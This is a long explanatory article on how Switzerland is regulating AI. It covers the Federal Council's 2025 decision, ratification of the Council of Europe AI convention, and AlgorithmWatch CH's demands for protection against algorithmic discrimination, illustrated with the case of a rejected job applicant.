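# Angela Müller and AlgorithmWatch CH on how Switzerland should regulate AI

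## The Federal Council's review and its decision of February 2025

Angela Müller is the executive director of AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich non-profit that campaigns for binding rules on algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI). She also sits on the executive board of AlgorithmWatch in Berlin. According to her AlgorithmWatch CH staff profile, *Dr. Angela Müller*, she has given expert evidence to the Swiss Parliament, the German Bundestag and the Council of Europe, a Strasbourg human rights organisation that includes Switzerland and is separate from the EU. She also advises the government she criticises, as a member of the Federal Media Commission and of expert groups within the Swiss Federal Administration.

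Since 2020, AlgorithmWatch CH has pressed the Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, to regulate AI. In 2024 it published an appeal in which a broad coalition warned that AI can discriminate and called on the government to act. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), which did the preparatory work for the government's decision, cited the appeal in its *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) as an example of the growing calls for clearer law. In *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, a June 2026 interview with Reto Heimann on the news site watson, Müller said she wants AI companies to have to meet conditions before their products reach the market, and the organisations that use those products to have to meet conditions too. Switzerland has no general law of that kind. Existing statutes such as the Data Protection Act apply to AI as they do to any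 other technology, and since 2023 the government has been working out what to add.

### How Switzerland makes a law

Most Swiss federal laws begin in the administration. The Federal Council instructs one of its departments to write a draft, then opens a consultation of at least three months in which cantons, parties and interest groups comment on it. The government revises the draft and sends it to Parliament with an explanatory dispatch. Both chambers can change the draft, but they have to agree on the same wording. If 50,000 voters then sign a petition within 100 days, the law goes to a popular vote.

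The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (the AI convention), the treaty at the centre of Swiss AI policy, must go through the same process. Signing it does not bind Switzerland until it is ratified, and for ratification OFCOM lists a consultation, a dispatch to Parliament and a possible referendum. The decision of February 2025 was therefore an instruction to civil servants, and everything in it can still change.

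### The review

In 2019, a working group from several federal departments concluded that existing law was in principle sufficient, though some fields needed clarification. The Federal Office of Justice has since described two changes: companies and public bodies took up AI in more and more fields, and two international texts appeared, the AI convention and the EU AI Act. The Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties according to the risk of a system's use.

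On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council ordered OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe Division to prepare an overview of possible approaches by the end of 2024. It left the outcome open but told the two offices to start from existing Swiss law, pay particular attention to fundamental rights, and look for approaches compatible with both international texts. About 25 federal agencies took part. OFCOM also heard from companies, academics and civil society groups at meetings during 2024, and that September Federal Councillor Albert Rösti, whose department includes OFCOM, invited experts from the same sectors to discuss the options.

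Three baseline analyses preceded the decision. In the legal analysis, the Federal Office of Justice compared Swiss law with the AI convention article by article. Swiss law already appeared sufficient on some points, such as the integrity of democratic processes, but fell short on transparency, legal remedies and procedural safeguards. It had no general duty to carry out an impact assessment, a documented check of how a system may affect people's rights, made before and during its use. The Data Protection Act requires something similar only for personal data. Swiss law also had no mechanism for supervising AI across the board. Outside the convention's scope, the office thought liability, patent and criminal law were mostly adequate, while copyright in training data remained contested and labour law needed some specific changes.

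For the sectoral analysis, the administration surveyed 66 federal agencies in spring 2024 and received 41 replies. The agencies work in fields as different as energy, finance and policing, yet OFCOM found that they faced similar problems with untraceable decisions, data protection and discrimination. Most respondents thought that purely sectoral rules, meaning rules written into the law of one field, would not suffice, and 80% were open to an overarching approach. They argued that a sector-by-sector method cannot guarantee every field suitable rules in time, that separate revisions may contradict one another, and that a common approach makes better use of staff and expertise. Their doubts carry weight because these agencies draft and apply sectoral rules. However, more than a third of the agencies surveyed did not reply, and the 80% agreed only that an overarching approach "does not seem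 out of place".

The third analysis covered 20 countries on six continents and gave the government no obvious model to copy. Britain and Israel preferred sectoral rules, while Brazil, Canada, South Korea and the EU states had chosen horizontal rules, which apply across all fields. All 20 countries saw a need to act, but very few of those outside the EU had binding law specifically on AI by autumn 2024.

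The review had less economic evidence to draw on. OFCOM found no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the EU AI Act. It also found no common position among businesses, though economiesuisse, the umbrella organisation of Swiss business, opposed AI-specific legislation on the EU model.

### The options

The Federal Council received the finished overview on 12 February 2025. OFCOM had measured each option against three aims: strengthening Switzerland as a location for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and increasing public trust in AI. Each option includes and expands on the one before it. In *Switzerland* (2025), the law firm VISCHER called them the mini, midi and maxi variants.

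Under the smallest option, each federal office would continue to adapt the law of its own field when it saw a need. Switzerland would not ratify the AI convention, and the offices would coordinate only through the usual procedures. This option would cost the least, leave companies the most freedom, and target rules at problems that had already arisen. OFCOM objected that different laws would handle problems common to all fields, above all the transparency of automated decisions, differently or not at all, and that protection of fundamental rights might come too late.

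The middle option was to ratify the AI convention and change Swiss law wherever the convention requires it, while sectoral work continued. The convention leaves states much freedom, so OFCOM outlined a minimal and a more extensive way to implement it. The two versions differ mainly in how much they would require of private companies.

| Subject | Minimum implementation | More extensive implementation |
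|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems as well |
| Impact assessment | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors, in less detail | More private actors, in more detail, possibly with confirmation by an authority |
| Discrimination | Possible further measures, but no wider fundamental rights guarantees | Possible new rights and duties, including against discrimination by private actors |
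| Supervision | Existing authorities, which could investigate but not issue decisions or sanctions | Possibly powers to issue decisions and impose sanctions |
| Federal coordination | An existing agency or a network of existing bodies | Possibly a new office |

Even the minimum version would go beyond self-regulation by companies, which OFCOM concluded would probably not meet the convention's requirements without any public measures. OFCOM also mentioned a change to the Data Protection Act that would apply to private companies as well as the state. The act currently requires an organisation to inform people when a machine alone has made an important decision about them. The minimum version could extend that duty to partly automated decisions. VISCHER gives the typical case, in which an AI system makes a preselection and a human merely confirms it.

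The largest option would add product regulation modelled on the EU AI Act, with the same risk levels and matching duties for suppliers and users of AI systems. Swiss exporters could gain easier access to the EU market, but only if Switzerland and the EU also extended their agreement on recognising each other's product tests, which OFCOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest. In the meantime, Switzerland would have roughly as many AI rules as an EU member state.

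### What the Federal Council decided

The government took the middle option on the day it received the overview. It explained its decision only briefly, and VISCHER complained that the press release offered "few concrete statements". OFCOM's assessment gives the fuller reasoning. Carrying on as before would hardly meet the three aims, because nobody would deal with the common problems together. Product regulation on the EU model might hold back business and create new barriers to imports from countries outside the EU. Ratifying the convention would bring Swiss protection up to an international standard without either drawback. Staying out would also have been diplomatically awkward, because Switzerland had chaired the negotiations, in which 57 countries took part, and had argued there for harmonised international rules.

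OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of the same date, sets out the four parts of the decision. Switzerland will incorporate the AI convention into its law, which the Federal Council's press release of that day, *AI regulation* (2025), describes as an intention to ratify. Any changes to legislation this requires should be specific to individual sectors as far as possible. Rules that apply across sectors should cover only central areas relevant to fundamental rights, and the government gave data protection as its example. Finally, there will be non-binding measures, such as industry standards and voluntary commitments. Work already under way in sectors such as health and transport will continue.

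The business federation economiesuisse welcomed the decision in *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* ("Good news from the Federal Council"), calling the approach far-sighted. But the preference for sectoral rules fits poorly with the government's own survey, in which most responding agencies thought such rules insufficient on their own. The agencies will still get most of what they asked for if the drafters read "relevant to fundamental rights" broadly enough to cover transparency and impact assessments in every field, but not if they take it to mean little more than data protection.

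The Federal Council also did not say whether it wanted the minimum or the more extensive version. VISCHER considered the most pressing question to be how far new rules would reach into the private sector, and expected them to affect companies only to a limited extent. The firm also inferred that supervisors would get no new power to impose sanctions. That inference is less certain than it seems, because OFCOM had proposed withholding such powers only in the minimum version.

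### From the decision to the draft

Rösti signed the convention in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025, according to *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, a publication of the Bern University of Applied Sciences (BFH). The Federal Department of Justice and Police is responsible for the legislation, which its Federal Office of Justice is drafting. OFCOM coordinates the non-binding measures and must produce a plan for implementing them. The draft and the plan were both due by the end of 2026.

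On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of interim progress, and OFCOM's updated web page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), now gives spring 2027 as the date for the consultation. That is later than the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* page had promised, which was a bill "to be submitted for consultation by the end of 2026". It is still compatible with OFCOM's 2025 statement that the department would prepare a draft by the end of 2026. Müller had already found the pace too slow, and the headline of Heimann's interview in June quotes her as calling the Swiss delay the result of intensive lobbying.

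The draft will contain rules on five matters:

- transparency
- data protection
- non-discrimination
- supervision
- risk assessment

The first four were on the government's list in February 2025. Risk assessment is new, but adding it hardly changes the government's approach, because the earlier list was expressly incomplete and the overview had already identified the lack of a duty to assess risks as one of the largest gaps in Swiss law. OFCOM has announced the subjects of the rules but not their content, so it is not publicly known whether they will follow the minimum or the more extensive version.

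OFCOM published two documents on non-binding measures that day. The first is a report on current and planned AI measures in sectors such as transport, energy, health and the media, based on a survey of all federal agencies. The second is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. It contains ready-made text at three levels of detail, from a short statement to a fuller set of commitments, and a suggested procedure for drafting the code. Adopting a code is voluntary, and critics and supporters of the Swiss approach disagree about what such codes can achieve. The implementation plan for the non-binding measures was still outstanding in October.

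Thirty members of parliament from both chambers founded a parliamentary group on AI ahead of the consultation, as Inside IT reported in *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). They are also interested in the international AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027. Schurter (2026) reported in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* that National Council members from all parliamentary groups want the summit to concentrate on global AI risks. On 13 November, the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it shared part of the motion's aim, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

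The domestic bill will take longer. VISCHER estimated in 2025 that several years would pass before any of the changes took effect, and a consultation in spring 2027 supports that estimate. Federal elections follow in October 2027, so the next Parliament will probably vote on the bill.

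## The Council of Europe convention: what they criticised and why they want it ratified

The bill due for consultation in spring 2027 is mainly meant to let Switzerland ratify the AI convention. AlgorithmWatch CH campaigned against parts of that treaty in early 2024, while governments were still negotiating it. By that November, it wanted Switzerland to sign and ratify it. Both positions depend on Article 3, which determines how far the treaty applies to private companies.

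### What the convention requires

The convention covers AI systems throughout their life cycle, from design to use. It sets aims and mostly lets each state choose how to meet them. The Federal Office of Justice's *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), a report on putting the treaty into Swiss law, describes the main duties.

| Article | What each state must do |
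|---|---|
| 5 | Keep AI from undermining democratic institutions and processes, including independent courts |
| 7 | Protect human dignity and personal autonomy |
| 8 | Ensure transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
| 10 | Ensure equality and uphold the ban on discrimination |
| 14 | Provide effective legal remedies, and give people the information they need to contest decisions based largely on AI |
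| 15 | Guarantee procedural rights where AI significantly affects human rights and, depending on the context, have people told that they are dealing with a machine |
| 16 | Set up a framework for finding, assessing and reducing risks, and consider banning uses it judges incompatible with human rights |
| 26 | Have one or more independent bodies monitor compliance |

None of these articles creates a new fundamental right. The ban on discrimination, for example, keeps the scope it already has in Swiss law, but the state has to make the ban as effective where AI is involved as it is elsewhere. The treaty largely exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use.

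The convention's provisions are not self-executing, as the Zurich law professor Florent Thouvenin (2026) explains in *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, so nobody can rely on them directly in a Swiss court. Parliament has to turn them into national law first. For example, a job applicant rejected by a recruitment program could benefit from Article 10 only through a Swiss statute.

Article 3 requires states to apply the convention to AI that public bodies use, or that companies run on their behalf. For other private activity, states only have to address the risks and effects of AI in a way that fits the convention's purpose. They can extend the convention's duties to companies or take other appropriate measures, and they must declare which they have chosen. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

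By 14 May 2025, Switzerland, the EU and 13 other states, including Canada and Japan, had signed the convention, according to a government answer reproduced in datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*. The convention enters into force after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. In June 2025 the European Commission's *Vorschlag für einen Beschluss des Rates über den Abschluss* (2025) proposed that the EU conclude the convention, the EU's equivalent of ratification.

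### The campaign of early 2024

A Council of Europe committee negotiated the text from September 2022. Its chair was Thomas Schneider, deputy director of OFCOM. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as observers, without a vote but with a right to be heard. Shortly before the final round, the public broadcaster's international service described two options for private companies in Swissinfo's *AI regulation: is the Swiss negotiator a US stooge?*

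Under the "opt-out" option, the treaty would bind both the public and private sectors, but a state could exempt companies for a time, subject to a review after a few years. Civil society groups and the EU preferred this. Under the "opt-in" option, the treaty would bind only the public sector, and governments would merely "seek to ensure" suitable measures for companies. US lobby groups strongly favoured opt-in. They wrote to Secretary of State Antony Blinken on 24 January 2024, arguing that binding standards for private industry would endanger American leadership in AI. The Swiss delegation also supported opt-in.

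AlgorithmWatch CH and more than 30 other organisations responded with an open letter asking the negotiating states not to let technology companies go unchecked. (Swissinfo counted more than 90 signatories to what appears to be the same letter, but its figure includes individual academics.) Müller and her colleague Estelle Pannatier set out the argument in a press release. Müller said in *Europe’s Approach to AI regulation* that regulation "opens up a blank check for Big Tech" if it does not reliably protect people from harm by private companies. Pannatier also criticised the exemption for national security, listing uses of AI that she thought too consequential for such gaps: curating news, selecting job applicants, surveilling migrants and deciding where police patrol.

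Canada, Japan and Britain sided with the United States. They argued that human rights conventions traditionally protect citizens against the state, not against private parties. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US think tank that followed the negotiations, replied that private companies pose the greatest threat in AI. The traditional view is a poor guide to the risks of something like hiring software, because a rejected applicant suffers the same harm whether a canton or a bank runs the program.

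Some critics blamed Schneider himself. The drafting group met without NGOs, academics or companies, who could comment only in plenary sessions. Rotenberg called this a "red flag". Anonymous sources told the news site Euractiv that the chair and the Council of Europe's secretariat had pushed the arguments of the US and other observers. Schneider answered that delegates needed a setting where they felt comfortable enough to compromise. He said that as a moderator he had to keep his own opinion out of the talks, and that all sides accused him of neglecting their position. He also defended the convention's global aim, saying that without the countries with the largest AI industries, Europe would remain a "closed club".

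Schneider drew complaints from every side and anonymous accusations of bias, but neither shows whether he was neutral as chair. The Swiss delegation's position is easier to judge, because it sided with the United States on the main point of dispute. Müller and Pannatier did not mention Schneider. They wrote that Switzerland had to take responsibility in negotiations it chaired.

The final Article 3 lies between the two options. It requires states to address risks from private actors, which is stronger than "seek to ensure", but they do not have to apply the convention's own duties to companies. Müller's "blank check" therefore describes the opt-in draft better than the final treaty, which imposes an obligation but lets each government decide how much protection to provide. The treaty keeps the national security exemption.

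### Why they wanted Switzerland to ratify it anyway

*Welche KI wollen wir?* ("Which AI do we want?"), AlgorithmWatch CH's November 2024 position paper on Swiss AI policy, describes signing and ratifying the convention as an important first step, provided Switzerland then implements it with determination and ambition.

This is consistent with the earlier campaign only because of the proviso. In early 2024 the text was still open, and the press release urged negotiators to use the "small window left" to correct it, but did not ask states to abandon the treaty. By November the wording was final, and Switzerland could only accept it or stay out. The freedom that Müller had criticised also allows a government to impose the convention's duties on companies and to cover national security in its own law.

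The passage on ratification leaves open whether the convention would be worth ratifying if it were only minimally implemented. The arguments of early 2024 give some reason to doubt it, since a government could point to its human rights treaty while leaving companies mostly alone. But even a minimal implementation would have to include a framework for assessing the risks of the state's own systems and an independent body to monitor compliance. Staying out would mean giving up both without regulating companies any more strictly. Supporting ratification therefore makes sense even for someone who expects a disappointing bill.

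### The verdict on the February 2025 decision

In February 2025, the Federal Council decided to ratify the convention, as the position paper had asked. Swissinfo's *Can Switzerland steer a safe course to AI innovation?* reported that AlgorithmWatch called the government's strategy a step in the right direction but "timid and not very far-sighted". It wanted faster and more decisive action on sustainability, people's rights, and the dominance of a few large AI companies, which it said had "reached alarming proportions".

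By contrast, economiesuisse had called the same decision far-sighted, partly because existing, technology-neutral law can already deal with many questions about AI. In *Federal Council decides on regulatory approach to AI in Switzerland*, the Swiss Bankers Association likewise welcomed a decision to add rules only where necessary. AlgorithmWatch CH also wants rules to be technology-neutral where possible, according to its position paper, but it disagrees with both groups about how much protection existing law fails to provide.

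The Alternative Liste (AL), a left-wing Zurich party, reached almost the same verdict as AlgorithmWatch in a column of 21 February 2025, parts of which closely follow the position paper's wording. The government had said it wanted to make AI's potential usable for Swiss business while minimising the risks to society. AL Zürich's *Mehr Mut bei der Regulation von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025) reads this as inviting companies to say which rules they would like and leaving the risks for later. The Federal Council has since rejected that reading, telling Parliament that its aims rank equally and expressly include protecting fundamental rights.

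Two of AlgorithmWatch's three complaints, about market power and sustainability, concern matters that the convention hardly touches. The treaty has no article on market power, and the Federal Office of Justice treats sustainability as outside its mandate for the bill. The Federal Council has promised separate work on sustainability and supported a parliamentary request for a report on AI's electricity consumption. An ambitious bill could address the complaint about rights, but the other two would need different laws.

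### How far the bill must bind companies

Min Li Marti, a Social Democrat in the National Council, raised the dispute over Article 3 in the Swiss Parliament. Her interpellation, a formal question to the government, cited an article in the online magazine *Republik* in which civil society organisations accused Switzerland of helping to weaken the convention under US pressure. She asked how sensible that had been, given that the United States might never ratify the convention. She also asked whether the government would settle for a minimal implementation or include private actors.

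The Federal Council replied on 14 May 2025 that the negotiations had met the goals of its 2022 mandate, above all the harmonisation of international rules. It explained that the wording on private actors was meant to suit different legal systems, especially outside Europe, so that more countries could ratify. It added that such differences mattered for Switzerland too. This is a reason for the compromise, but it does not address the charge of American pressure.

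On Marti's second question, the government said that the rules would primarily affect the state. Companies would also face duties "where necessary", in cases that potentially affect fundamental rights. The government said bans on particular practices remained possible, but it was too early to name any. It thus ruled out exempting companies altogether, but did not choose between the minimum and the more extensive version.

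The duties the convention requires of private companies depend largely on when a company can affect fundamental rights in the legal sense. In Switzerland these rights bind the state and rarely bind private parties directly. Thouvenin concludes that the convention requires duties for private actors in only a few situations. One is equal pay for women and men, which the constitution guarantees against private employers too. Another is activity that affects how democracy works, which in his view means mainly the media and large communication platforms. He argues that a general duty on companies to make their AI transparent would interfere with economic freedom and property rights, and that a legislator could hardly justify it. He still suggests that Switzerland go beyond the treaty's minimum where it makes sense, for example on the duty to tell people about automated decisions.

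The Federal Office of Justice starts from the somewhat broader principle of intervening where fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect between private parties, though with softer requirements than for public bodies. Including indirect effect could make a large difference, because Article 35 of the constitution obliges the state to uphold fundamental rights throughout the legal order, including between private parties where the rights are suited to it. That gives AlgorithmWatch CH an argument from Swiss law for covering companies. If Thouvenin's narrower reading prevails, the "blank check" concern will prove largely justified in Switzerland, at least regarding what the treaty itself requires.

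### The working day of October 2025

The Federal Office of Justice put these questions to about 60 people from politics, administration, business, research and civil society on 27 October 2025. Müller attended, as did Thouvenin and representatives of economiesuisse, Google, Microsoft, the trade union Syndicom and the Federal Commission against Racism. The office appears to have assigned Müller to the group on equality and non-discrimination in the morning and the one on democracy in the afternoon, according to its programme, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*. The report of the day lists her as a participant but records opinions by group, so it does not show which ones she shared.

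Participants broadly agreed that transparency, traceability and responsibility should apply in both the public and private sectors. Several groups wanted people always to know whether they were dealing with a human or an AI system, which participants regarded as a minimum standard for companies as well as the state. Some participants wanted the same basic rules for both sectors, for legal certainty and equal treatment, while others wanted room for cantons and industries to find their own solutions. Several groups were very reluctant to accept new bans, but the democracy group favoured a few specific ones.

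Participants also discussed which companies the duties should apply to. Because the Federal Council rejected product regulation, the bill will mainly cover organisations that use AI or offer it under their own responsibility. Several groups wanted to include developers, since the largest risks arise when companies design and train a system. The group on automated decisions was divided. Some members pointed out that small firms often lack the means to analyse the risks of a system they have bought, while others pointed out that only the user decides what the system is for. Both points are sound, and they support dividing the duties more than assigning them all to one party. In the democracy discussion, participants proposed an independent supervisor modelled on Swissmedic, the agency that authorises medicines.

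The office said it would take the results into account, but it did not present them as representative or as a majority view. Work on voluntary measures has continued alongside the bill. In February 2026 Rösti chaired a meeting on implementing the convention. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants focused on industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, and heard ideas on self-regulation from the media and energy industries.

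### Does lobbying explain the delay?

In the headline of Heimann's June 2026 interview, Müller calls the Swiss delay the "result of intensive lobbying". In the press release of early 2024, she had said that promises to rein in Big Tech tend to disappear during negotiations, very likely in part because companies spend millions of euros on lobbying. That earlier claim was about the content of European rules, and there is better evidence that lobbying influenced those rules than that it affected the Swiss timetable.

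American industry groups lobbied against binding rules for companies in the convention, and the Swiss delegation supported the option they preferred. In 2025 the Federal Council chose an approach that Swiss business associations welcomed. This does not prove that lobbying decided the outcome. Switzerland had its own reason to want flexibility, because fundamental rights have limited force between private parties there. Ministers may also prefer light rules, and the headline of Schurter's October 2026 article describes Rösti as wanting weak AI regulation.

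The Federal Council gave Marti a more ordinary explanation for the timetable, saying it had based the deadlines on the time needed to draft a law of this size. It also planned to assess the law's regulatory effects. Swissinfo noted in *Switzerland in no rush to tame artificial intelligence* that a referendum could delay the final rules by another couple of years. The postponement to spring 2027 was not a complete surprise, because the Federal Office of Justice had written in November 2025 that the consultation would open in late 2026 or early 2027.

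Procedure does not explain why the government waited until November 2023 to order its review, four years after a federal working group had found existing law sufficient in principle. Lobbying may have contributed, but the government also had reason to wait for the convention and the EU AI Act, neither of which was finished. A record of companies asking for a postponement, or of officials changing the schedule after meeting them, would support Müller's claim. In their public reactions to the February 2025 decision, economiesuisse and the bankers asked for few new rules but did not ask for a delay, although delay also suits a company that wants no new rules. On the public evidence, lobbying more plausibly explains why the rules may demand little of companies than why they are taking so long.

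## The protections they want in Swiss law

Müller and Pannatier set out the protections they want in AlgorithmWatch CH's position paper of November 2024. Its most concrete part covers software that helps make decisions about people, for example by sorting job applications, scoring borrowers or looking for benefit fraud.

### The demands

Müller and Pannatier ask most of public authorities, because fundamental rights bind the state directly. An authority that uses software to decide about people would have to:

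- set conditions for the system when buying or developing it
- carry out an impact assessment, even if the software makes only part of the decision
- enter the system in a public register, with its purpose, its model, who is responsible for it and the results of the impact assessment
- tell the people affected that a system contributed to the decision
- give them reasons, and all the information they need to appeal

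The list for companies is shorter, but the ban on discrimination and compulsory impact assessments should apply to them too. Anyone who alleges discrimination should face a lighter burden of proof and have access to collective remedies, which let a group or organisation bring a case that would be hard for one person to bring alone. Employers should audit their recruitment software and train their personnel staff. Employees should have stronger rights to information and a say when employers introduce algorithms at work, though Müller and Pannatier add that employers must not use consultation to shift responsibility onto staff.

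The paper lists supervision among its goals but doesn't name an authority or specify its powers. Its general aim is that people should be able to understand decisions influenced by software, including those made by companies, but it spells out the duties to notify people and give reasons only for public authorities.

Müller and Pannatier call bans a last resort, for uses whose effects on people are incompatible with the idea of a democratic society. They would ban:

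- biometric recognition in publicly accessible places, whether live or from recordings
- emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, for example to help people with disabilities
- biometric sorting of people by sensitive characteristics
- certain forms of predictive policing that rely on complex algorithms
- certain forms of social scoring, by the state or by companies

The bans would extend to selling and exporting the technology. A Swiss developer could not sell a face recognition system for public squares to a buyer abroad, even if nobody used it in Switzerland. For policing and scoring, the bans would cover "certain forms", and Parliament would have to define which ones, which is the hardest part of the drafting.

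### A rejected applicant

Suppose an employer receives 300 applications. Software trained on the employer's past hiring ranks them, and a recruiter looks over the ranking and invites the top ten. A qualified woman with a foreign surname is not among them. *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software may score women's applications lower if the employer used to hire mostly men. Nadja Braun Binder, a law professor in Basel, and Florent Thouvenin led this legal opinion for two federal advisory bodies, the Commission for Women's Issues (EKF) and the Commission against Racism (EKR).

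If the employer is a private firm, she may never learn that software was involved. The Data Protection Act requires the firm to tell her only if no human assessed the substance of the decision. Legal scholars disagree about how much human involvement removes this duty, but according to the opinion, it does not apply if a person with the necessary expertise and authority could still examine the result. The recruiter in this example could have opened her file, so the firm can argue that it did not have to tell her. If the software decided alone, she can ask for the logic behind the decision and for a person to review it.

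Her chances then depend on why the software marked her down. If the reason was her sex, the Gender Equality Act applies, whether a person or a machine made the choice, and the employer remains responsible. Article 8 lets her demand written reasons. Article 6 eases the burden of proof for a list of matters that includes pay, promotion and dismissal but not hiring. Braun Binder and colleagues expect this easing to be especially helpful against algorithms, but they give hiring as an example.

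If the reason was her surname, she has no comparable statute to invoke against a private firm. She would have to rely on general provisions such as Article 28 of the Civil Code, which protects a person's "personality", meaning interests such as dignity and reputation. It is unclear which forms of algorithmic discrimination that article covers.

A federal office faces stricter rules. The constitution forbids it to discriminate by origin as well as by sex. It must label any decision that a machine made alone, and under the constitutional right to be heard, the candidate must be able to understand a formal decision. But the office doesn't have to tell her about software that only ranked the candidates, either.

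| | Private firm today | Federal office today | What the demands would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that software was used | Only if it decided alone | Only if it decided alone, with a label on the decision | Notice of partly automated decisions and a public register, both spelled out for authorities |
| Learning why | Written reasons if she alleges sex discrimination; the logic if software decided alone | Also the right to be heard | Reasons and all the information needed to appeal, spelled out for authorities |
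| Ban on discrimination | Clear for sex, uncertain for origin | Covers sex, origin and other grounds | A ban that also binds companies |
| Proving it | No easing for hiring | No easing for hiring | A lighter burden of proof |
| Group cases | Equality organisations can sue over sex discrimination, under certain conditions | The same | Collective remedies for algorithmic discrimination generally |

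With either employer, her biggest problem is proving discrimination. Ranking software seldom uses sex or origin openly. It relies on proxies, other details that stand in for the protected characteristic, and usually nobody can see which ones. Braun Binder and colleagues argue that the law should treat the use of proxies as direct discrimination, since employers could otherwise use them to escape the ban. Even so, a single rejection doesn't prove discrimination. The pattern emerges only from many cases, or from a test in which someone feeds the software invented applications and checks whether it recommends only men. The applicant can't run such a test, although the employer can.

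This is the best argument for a lighter burden of proof, and it is also why the demands depend on one another. Being told that software ranked her would not by itself protect her any better. But even with a lighter burden, she would have to make discrimination plausible before the employer had to answer, and for that she needs to know that software ranked her and preferably how it treated others.

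### How good is the evidence of a gap?

In September 2024, AlgorithmWatch CH handed the Federal Council an appeal asking it to make protection against discrimination a priority of any AI rules. Forty-five organisations, more than 70 figures from research and business, and members of both chambers of Parliament from six parties supported the appeal. This support could help in a vote, but it does not show that the law has gaps.

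The legal opinion is much better evidence. According to EKF and EKR's *Zusammenfassung Rechtsgutachten «Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung»*, the official summary, Swiss law protects people inadequately against discrimination of any kind, with or without algorithms. Only employees discriminated against because of their sex are comparatively well protected. Even protection against public authorities is doubtful, according to the summary, partly because the law on indirect discrimination is unsettled. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule hits one group much harder than others, and the Federal Supreme Court has so far found it only in cases about sex. "There is no legal vacuum, but protection is fragmented", Braun Binder said in Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*.

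The two commissions exist to oppose discrimination, so their choice of subject is no surprise. Thouvenin's involvement is more significant because he reads the AI convention narrowly and doubts that a general transparency duty for companies could be justified. He still reached the same conclusion about discrimination by private parties as campaigners who want much stricter rules. The opinion is a legal analysis and does not measure how often Swiss employers' software discriminates. As a Swiss example, EKR president Ursula Schneider Schüttel said that some car insurers use AI models to set premiums and that young men without a typically Swiss surname end up paying more.

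EKF and EKR's own recommendations, set out in *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung* (2025), overlap heavily with the position paper. The commissions want a general equality act with a lighter burden of proof, mostly free court proceedings and a right for specialised organisations to sue. They also want a public register of federal systems and random checks of AI-supported decisions, and they want public administration to use AI only if officials, the people affected and appeal bodies can follow its reasoning. According to EKF and EKR's *Diskriminierende Algorithmen* (2025), Interior Minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider opened the conference where the commissions presented the opinion. She told Swissinfo that she took the recommendations seriously, but left any change in the law to the Federal Council and Parliament.

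### Are targeted repairs enough?

economiesuisse's objection to a broad AI law is that many existing laws already cover AI, so Parliament need only repair them where they fail. The applicant's case partly bears this out. The Gender Equality Act covers ranking software without mentioning AI. Two short amendments would help her considerably: adding hiring to Article 6, and extending the duty of notice to partly automated decisions.

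The legal opinion proposes the second of these, but only for decisions that are "essentially" partly automated. That is more workable than the position paper's wording, which would require notice for any contribution by a system and so treat a program that only flags a missing certificate the same as one that ranks the candidates. The commissions would set different duties for companies and the state.

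Her surname is a harder case for economiesuisse because no existing statute clearly forbids a private employer to reject her for her origin, so a small amendment would have little law to extend. The opinion suggests that courts could treat discrimination as a violation of personality under Article 28. This would require no new law, but a claimant would need the money and evidence to bring a case. A general equality act would be more reliable, but it would apply to every private employer and landlord, whether or not they use AI, so business would have good reason to call it more than a repair.

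economiesuisse is therefore right that the answer need not be a law about AI. Müller and Pannatier do not want a single AI law either, and Braun Binder and colleagues favour technology-neutral rules precisely because the gap is older than the technology. The real disagreement is over how much new protection the neutral rules should contain. The AI convention will not settle it, because it does not require Switzerland to widen its bans on discrimination. The draft law could thus include a chapter on non-discrimination, satisfy the convention and still leave the applicant without a clear claim over her surname.

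### What a voluntary promise would give her

The government is also counting on non-binding measures. It reported that when its advisory board on digital policy discussed them in February 2026, participants from politics, business, research and civil society broadly welcomed combining them with legislation. The reason it gave was that a law usually takes several years, while voluntary measures can start sooner.

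A code could help job applicants before any statute takes effect. An employer could promise to tell candidates about ranking software, test the software with invented applications and have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected files. The tests would catch some discrimination before it harmed anyone.

Her position is weaker if the employer has not signed, or has signed but ignores the promise. A code cannot ease her burden of proof in court, give an organisation the right to sue for her or oblige an authority to investigate. The employers most likely to sign are probably those that already take some care. *Which AI do we want?*, Müller and Pannatier's English summary of the position paper, argues that society should not have to "rely on the discretion of tech companies". The full paper also warns against leaving too much to technical standards, because industry dominates the bodies that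 write them. Codes make sense as a stopgap and as practical guidance, but only a statute can create most of the protections she lacks.

### The platform bill

A user whose post disappears from a large social network may soon have clearer rights than a rejected job applicant. On 29 October 2025 the Federal Council opened the consultation on a law for communication platforms and search engines (the platform bill). According to the Swiss government's *New law on communication platforms and search engines* (2025), the bill covers services that at least 10% of the population (currently about 900,000 people) use each month, such as Facebook, X, TikTok and Google.

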